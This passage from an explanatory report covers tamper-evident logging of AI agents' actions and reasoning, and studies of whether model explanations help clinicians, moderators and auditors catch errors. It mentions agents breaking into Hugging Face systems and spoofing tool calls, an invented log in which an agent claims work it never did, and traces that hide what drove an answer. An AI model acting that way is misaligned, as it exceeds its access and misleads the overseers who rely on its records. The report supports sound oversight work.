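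Neither format has evidence from real use. Ojewale and colleagues wrote a working program and a sample log, and call for field experiments. JFrog describes its components but does not report on them in operation, and its examples are invented. JFrog also sells the kind of storage that the proposal requires.

Research systems do no better. Ren and colleagues looked for five things in studies of trading agents: time-stamped inputs, reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and settings, and human intervention. By their provisional count, no study recorded more than three.

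### Where the recorder sits

The recording software can receive events from the program that runs the agent, read that program's transcript, or capture the network traffic between the agent and the model. Each method misses whatever doesn't pass through it. If a doctor pastes a patient's notes into a different chatbot, none of these methods will record that exchange.

The agent must not be able to change the log. Ren and colleagues treat a record that an agent can rewrite as only the agent's account, however detailed it is. JFrog's proposal keeps the log store and the signing key away from any tool the agent can call. The proposal cites an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reviewers found spoofed tool calls in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Having the guideline database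 record each search would therefore be safer than relying on the agent's transcript.

### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. Ojewale and colleagues use the SHA-256 hash function and begin the chain with a fixed starting value.

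A toy rule shows how the chain works. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the number in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. The starting value is 123. The platform's log of the woman's post might then have these three entries:

| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | If someone changes 43 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Policy version | 12 | 873 | 873 |
| 2. Reports in the prompt | 43 | 154 | 114 |
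| 3. Confidence in the verdict (%) | 90 | 168 | 888 |

Suppose an employee changes the number of reports from 43 to 3. The second entry now gives 114, which doesn't match the stored fingerprint of 154. If she replaces 154 with 114, the second entry matches but the third no longer does, because 7 × 114 + 90 is 888 and the log contains 168. She would have to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change.

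The toy rule would give 1,043 reports the same fingerprint as 43, but nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 fingerprint.

### Signatures, timestamps and an outside copy

An employee who can edit the whole file can still recalculate the chain. The sequence 873, 114, 888 is consistent, so only someone who remembers 168 would know that it is wrong.

Digital signatures make this harder. The platform's software signs each fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An employee without the secret key can calculate 888 but cannot sign it. The signature also shows whose key signed the entry, which matters when a hospital, a software firm and a model company all write to one log.

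But the platform holds the signing key, so it could rewrite the log on the ninth day, when it answers the appeal, and sign everything again. A trusted timestamp protects against this. An outside service receives the fingerprint 168, adds the time from its own clock and signs both. The platform could also get a timestamp for the rewritten log, but it would show the later date. A timestamp proves only that the record existed by a certain time, so the software should request one promptly. It doesn't need one for every entry, because a timestamp on the latest fingerprint covers all the entries before it.

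The platform could also delete the log and its timestamps, or just the last few entries. If the third entry disappears, the remaining fingerprints, 873 and 154, still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that auditors can detect a shortened log by recalculating the chain, but that works only if the auditors know where the chain should end. An outside party that holds the latest fingerprint would know. It would learn nothing about the woman from the fingerprint, but it would need a full copy of the log to restore the missing entries. The platform could encrypt that copy.

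| What happens | What reveals it |
|---|---|
| Someone edits one entry | The hash chain |
| Someone without the key edits an entry and recalculates the chain | The signatures |
| The platform rewrites and re-signs the log days later | The timestamp |
| The platform deletes the last entries or the whole log | The outside copy |
| The software never records an event | None of these |
| The model writes misleading reasoning | None of these |

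### An intact record can still be wrong

JFrog's proposal openly acknowledges the limits in the last two rows. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the text and that nobody has changed it since, but the signer may still have left out important facts or recorded false ones.

In the proposal's sample log, the agent reports that it has added a feature to a file, but the SHA-256 fingerprint recorded for the file is that of an empty file. The sample is invented, and the fingerprint is presumably a placeholder. But if a real agent produced such a log without having done the work, a signature would preserve both the false claim and the fingerprint that contradicts it.

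Someone has to compare the log with records that the agent doesn't control. In Ren and colleagues' invented case, the agent treats its holding as 3,000 shares, but the broker's statement shows 2,800. The hospital could compare its log with what the pharmacy dispensed, and the platform could compare the number of reports in its log with the number in its separate reporting system. In the reasoning text, only the facts it cites can be checked this way against something outside the model. To learn whether the reasoning produced the answer, an investigator has to experiment.

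### Running the decision again

To experiment on a past decision, an investigator must run the model again, and the result may differ even if she changes nothing. Ren and colleagues cite tests in which frontier models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. The small models in those tests almost always repeated their decisions but were right only 20% to 42% of the time, so a hospital shouldn't choose a model for its consistency alone.

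An agent's run is harder to repeat because small differences accumulate across steps. If each of five steps has a 90% chance of coming out the same way, and the steps vary independently, the agent repeats the whole sequence about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

One failed repetition is therefore weak evidence that the log is false. If the model removes the woman's post in 70% of runs, a single rerun would leave it up three times in ten, even though the log of the original removal is accurate. The log is the evidence of what happened on the day, while repeated runs show how the model tends to behave and what influences it. Even a rerun that reaches the same verdict doesn't show that the model reached it in the same way.

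The investigator should reuse the saved search results, or she will be testing today's guideline database as well as the model. With an open model, she can also reuse the settings and the random numbers that the model used to choose words, though different hardware may still change the outcome.

She has much less control with hosted models. The temperature setting usually controls how much a model's word choice varies, and recent Claude models accept only the default value. From the 21 October 2026 version of its interface, Anthropic rejects requests that set the temperature on any model. The provider may also have withdrawn the model by the time anyone complains.

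She also can't change a hosted model's trace to see whether the answer changes, as Lanham and colleagues did. Claude models since version 4.6 won't continue an answer the customer has begun, and Anthropic doesn't let customers edit the encrypted reasoning. She can change only the prompt, for example by deleting the admitting doctor's note.

An independent auditor may not be able to resume from the original reasoning. The encrypted reasoning of several recent Claude models works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. OpenAI discards a customer's encrypted reasoning if it comes from another organisation or another family of models. The hospital would have to let the auditor use the hospital's account while the model is still available.

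### Storage, privacy and access

Storage is no more of an obstacle for a hospital than for a platform. OpenAI says its models may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens to reason about a problem. At about four characters per token, a 10,000-token trace is 40 kilobytes. A hospital that saved 1,000 traces of that size a day would need about 15 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

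The inputs can take up far more space. If the patient's record is 200 kilobytes and an agent rereads it at each of 20 steps, saving every prompt in full would take 4 megabytes per case. The software can instead save the record once and refer to it by its fingerprint at each step. Searching the log is harder than storing it. Ojewale and colleagues expect systems in constant use to produce millions of entries, so auditors will need software to search them and flag anything unusual.

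Asking for summaries adds little to the cost, because Anthropic charges for all of a model's reasoning whether or not the customer receives a summary. Leaving the summary out makes the answer start a little sooner, but a hospital that does this loses the only readable account of the reasoning.

Privacy is a better reason to save less. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging facts about an exchange instead of its text where possible, and removing sensitive passages. One option is to log only a fingerprint of the text, which can later show whether a document is the original but can't be used to recover a lost one.

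The fingerprint of a short text can also reveal the text itself. A century has only about 36,500 dates, so anyone who finds the fingerprint of a patient's date of birth can calculate the fingerprint of every possible date and see which one matches. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before calculating the fingerprint, and storing that number separately.

The same arrangement lets the hospital delete personal data without breaking the chain. The chain contains only fingerprints, and the texts and random numbers are kept in a separate store. When the hospital no longer has a reason to keep a patient's text, it deletes the text and its random number. The fingerprint still connects the entries before and after it, but no longer reveals anything useful about the patient.

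The log will contain some of the hospital's most sensitive material, so it is a target for attackers. The recording software should be able to add entries but not read or change them. Ojewale and colleagues would also record each time someone opens the log. They suggest giving outsiders a signed reference with a few harmless details, such as the model version. An auditor could check this reference without seeing the patient's notes.

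With a hosted model, access also depends on the provider, because only the provider can decrypt the original reasoning. The hospital should still save the encrypted copy, since it may be the only one outside the provider's control. Anthropic doesn't present this copy as evidence for a later dispute, so a hospital that wants to use it that way should have its contract require the provider to decrypt the reasoning for a court or regulator, and to remain able to do so for as long as the hospital keeps the log.

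## Do explanations help the people who review decisions?

Explanations help people accept right recommendations more reliably than they help them reject wrong ones. Some clinicians have become more accurate after reading a model's explanations, but in other trials explanations gave little protection against a biased model or made people more likely to accept a wrong answer. This is a problem for rules such as the FDA's independent-review criterion, which depend on readers being able to tell from the basis for a recommendation when it is wrong.

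### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients unaided, then six with AI predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations, which marked the areas of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

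The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. That difference of about two points could easily be chance. Its 95% range runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

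According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the problem by marking irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. An explanation can therefore correctly identify what influenced a model and still fail because the reader doesn't recognise it as a warning.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a smaller experiment with a similar result, in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when highlighting accompanied the prediction. The gain from adding highlighting was not statistically significant.

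### Automation bias and a fluent account

Automation bias, or relying too much on an automated suggestion, is more than laziness. If a system is usually right and checking takes effort, people learn to skip the check because doing so usually does no harm. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) notes that automation bias increases under mental strain, and that a language model's fluent explanation makes its advice more credible.

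An unfaithful explanation could make the bias worse even for a doctor who checks it. If the model copied the admitting doctor's suggestion for the man with pneumonia, the second doctor would still find nothing wrong when she checked the explanation, because the model would have generated an argument that fit. A bare answer might have made her work out the treatment herself.

The second doctor would also count one opinion twice. Suppose there are two possible drugs, and the admitting doctor and the model each choose the right one 80% of the time. If they choose independently and agree, they are right 94% of the time (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the model copied the admitting doctor, they are still right only 80% of the time. The second doctor can't tell which figure applies if the explanation leaves out the note.

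Training doesn't remove the bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and this group's diagnostic reasoning scores were significantly lower. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the course reduced the effect of the errors.

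### Clinicians who read written reasons

Access to a language model has not consistently improved doctors' performance. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three randomised trials. In the first, published in 2024, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, doctors using it made better decisions about patient care but took longer. In a 2026 trial, doctors made better diagnoses whether they consulted the AI before or after forming their own opinion, but they did not clearly outperform the AI working alone.

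These trials tested the effect of having a model more than the effect of its reasons. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups, and each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI, and the other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

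| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| A diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points |

This is the best evidence that written reasons help clinicians, but part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of the 20 cases when it gave step-by-step reasons and 75% when it gave a bare diagnosis, a difference of one case. Radiologists who always copied its answer would therefore have scored five points higher in the step-by-step group, and the actual gap between the two groups was 7.2 points.

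The researchers call the third format a chain of thought, but it is a rationale written afterwards, not a reasoning trace of the kind a platform would store. GPT-4 wrote it for the radiologist, in about 190 words. The published example opens with the diagnosis, metastatic cancer of the eye, and then lists the findings that support it. The trial suggests that a short, well-organised rationale can be useful, but it doesn't show what effect a raw trace would have.

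### When a citation supports a wrong answer

Average accuracy can hide the mistakes that an explanation causes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with the guidelines, textbooks or case reports it cited. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and they corrected nearly five mistakes for every right answer they changed to a wrong one.

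Their response to the AI depended heavily on whether they thought a citation supported it.

| Situation | No citation seemed to support the AI | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician switched to the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician gave up the right answer | 2 of 25 (8%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

If apparent support caused these differences, it added 43 percentage points to the chance of a correction and 57 to the chance of a harmful change. It would then do more good than harm only where cases that allow a correction are at least 1.3 times as common as cases that allow a harmful change. In this study they were 3.6 times as common. The ratio could easily fall below 1.3 for a specialist who is usually right and works with a mediocre system.

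The cause is uncertain, however. Physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see the citation as support. Everyone also saw citations, so the study can't show how they would have responded to the same advice without any. Highlighting may have a similar effect. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) cites research in which highlighted reasoning helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

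There is little good evidence on whether explanations save reviewers time. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reports that doctors took an average of 26 minutes to read a CT scan and write the report without AI, and 13 minutes with a system that shows its reasoning. But the system also drafted the report, which doctors could copy and edit, so the saving may have had nothing to do with the reasoning. The times are the doctors' own estimates, and the study did not measure whether their reports were correct.

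### Full trace, summary or answer only

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, compared explanation formats by having 559 lay people work on ten logic problems from a US law school entrance test with an AI that got five of them right. People who saw only the AI's answers solved 6.18 problems on average, those who also saw a reasoning summary solved 6.11, and those who saw a full trace solved 5.46. All three groups thought they had solved about eight. The people with summaries trusted the AI more than those who saw only answers, although they did no better.

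The result for full traces is less certain than the result for summaries. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, whose traces aren't public. Only the full-trace group had to click a button to see the final answer. A better-written trace, shown together with its answer, might have done less harm.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants to judge whether an AI's answers were right, a task closer to a reviewer's. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from an Indian engineering entrance exam that was too hard for most of them. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

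| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Later rationale arguing that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later rationale arguing for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown a trace accepted more right answers than people given no explanation, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These figures don't support the study's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The one-sided rationale fits that conclusion better, since it increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers. With only 25 people per group, though, most of these differences could be due to chance, including the apparent advantage of hearing both sides.

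Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who judged like the people with full traces would catch 46 of the wrong ones and reject 225 of the right ones. With no explanation, she would still catch 46 but would reject 356 right ones, so the trace would reduce false alarms without helping her find more mistakes.

The two studies disagree about whether full traces help, possibly because their readers differed in ability. The people in Fernandes and colleagues' study could solve many of the problems themselves and beat the AI on average, so a long trace may have distracted them. In Palod and colleagues' study, people who said they already knew the answer judged the AI most accurately with no explanation (80.0% right, against 63.6% with a trace). People who said they couldn't solve the problem did better with a trace (58.9% against 46.7%). These subgroups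 are small, but the pattern makes sense. If it holds, junior doctors and consultants may need different amounts of explanation.

People are also poor judges of which explanation tells them most. Palod and colleagues' participants rated the one-sided rationale the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the real trace the least helpful, even though a different model had written the rationale after seeing the answer, with no record of how the first model reached it. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) likewise found that readers rated raw traces less faithful and harder to follow than summaries or rationales written afterwards.

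### Finding the faulty step

The layout of an explanation affects how well reviewers find mistakes in it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted one error in some of GPT-5's explanations and showed 50 people six formats. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of sound explanations. When the model set out a plan before carrying it out, those figures were 57.1% and 19.2%, although slightly more people preferred this format.

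Each percentage seems to be based on only about two dozen judgements. The final answers were also right before the researchers planted the errors, so the study tests proofreading more than the harder task of doubting a consistent argument for a wrong conclusion.

Interactive tools may help reviewers more than better-written explanations. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, 125 people checked reasoning either as ordinary text or in interfaces that let them move through it. They detected errors 73.5% of the time with the text and 85.6% of the time with an interactive graph. They also took less time with the graph, averaging 58 seconds per question instead of 65. This is a practical argument for step-level records, because software can build such a graph much more easily if the steps are already separate.

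None of these experiments could test whether readers notice missing information, because the planted errors were in the text they read. The admitting doctor's note and the forty-three reports would be missing from the trace, and no layout can help a reviewer find a fact that isn't there.

### Moderators and the people they moderate

Researchers have studied moderators far less than doctors. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability and Hate Speech*, measured how quickly working moderators judged posts with different explanations. Generic explanations didn't change their speed, and the moderators often ignored them. Structured explanations reduced their decision time by 7.4%, or about 1.5 seconds on a 20-second decision. That saving adds up over millions of posts, but speed doesn't measure whether a moderator would notice a wrong verdict. A moderator who reviews hundreds of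 posts a shift has a strong incentive to trust a tidy rationale, so the dermatologists' results are a better guide to the risk of accepting wrong verdicts.

A reason seems to help users if it is specific. In *Common sense or censorship*, Gonçalves, Weber and colleagues (2021) showed 2,870 people in the US, the Netherlands and Portugal a removal with either no explanation, a link to the platform's rules or a specific explanation. The link made people see the outcome as less fair and reduced their trust. A platform that answers the woman with a link to its hate-speech policy may therefore do worse than one that says nothing, whatever the Digital Services Act requires.

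Much of the other evidence comes from the discussion site Reddit. *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 907 users a few hours after they had a post removed. More than a third did not understand why. Users who received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair and to say they would post again. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) examined 32 million posts and found that users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators worked no better than those from bots.

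Reddit's moderators chose when to give reasons, so users who received them may have differed from those who didn't. The studies also measured whether explanations satisfied or educated users, and a false explanation could do both. If the platform told the woman that rule H2.f forbids comparing people to animals, she might avoid such quotations in future, even if the platform had decided her case based on the number of reports.

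Being able to appeal doesn't necessarily make people feel better treated. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, tested several forms of appeal against automated moderation. None made people see the decision as fairer, compared with having no appeal. Appeals may still correct mistakes, which is the better reason to offer them.

### Auditors and investigators

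Someone who investigates a complaint or an accident can make better use of explanations than a doctor on a ward round, because she has days instead of minutes and can compare many cases. For example, a recruiter who opens one trace sees a remark about an eighteen-month employment gap, while an auditor who reads 300 traces may see that nearly every applicant with a gap has a low score.

She also reviews cases where mistakes are more common. The reviewer who caught 46 wrong recommendations also rejected 225 right ones, so only 17% of her rejections were justified. If she reviewed 1,000 disputed cases, of which 400 were wrong, with no better judgement, she would catch 184 wrong ones and reject 150 right ones, so 55% of her rejections would be justified.

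Full traces contain evidence that shorter accounts lack. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical tests, a second model caught far more misled answers by reading traces than by reading final responses. That model had been told what to look for, so it was closer to an auditor than to a busy doctor. Reviewers of the Hugging Face break-in also found spoofed tool calls by reading agents' transcripts. A one-paragraph summary might have omitted those calls.

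However, having time and being suspicious don't enable a reader to see which steps caused a model's answer. When Tutek and colleagues asked people how well each step supported the answer, the ratings barely matched the steps' measured effect. An auditor would do better to use the trace to form suspicions and then rerun the case to test them.

There is little direct evidence on human auditors. Lim and colleagues recruited their participants in university classes, and most other studies of formats used members of the public. Conklin and North plan to compare ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning, and a workspace for inspecting and revising the reasoning, and to record how often people accept wrong advice. But they will recruit general chatbot users, so even good results would not show how much a professional investigator gains from a full trace.
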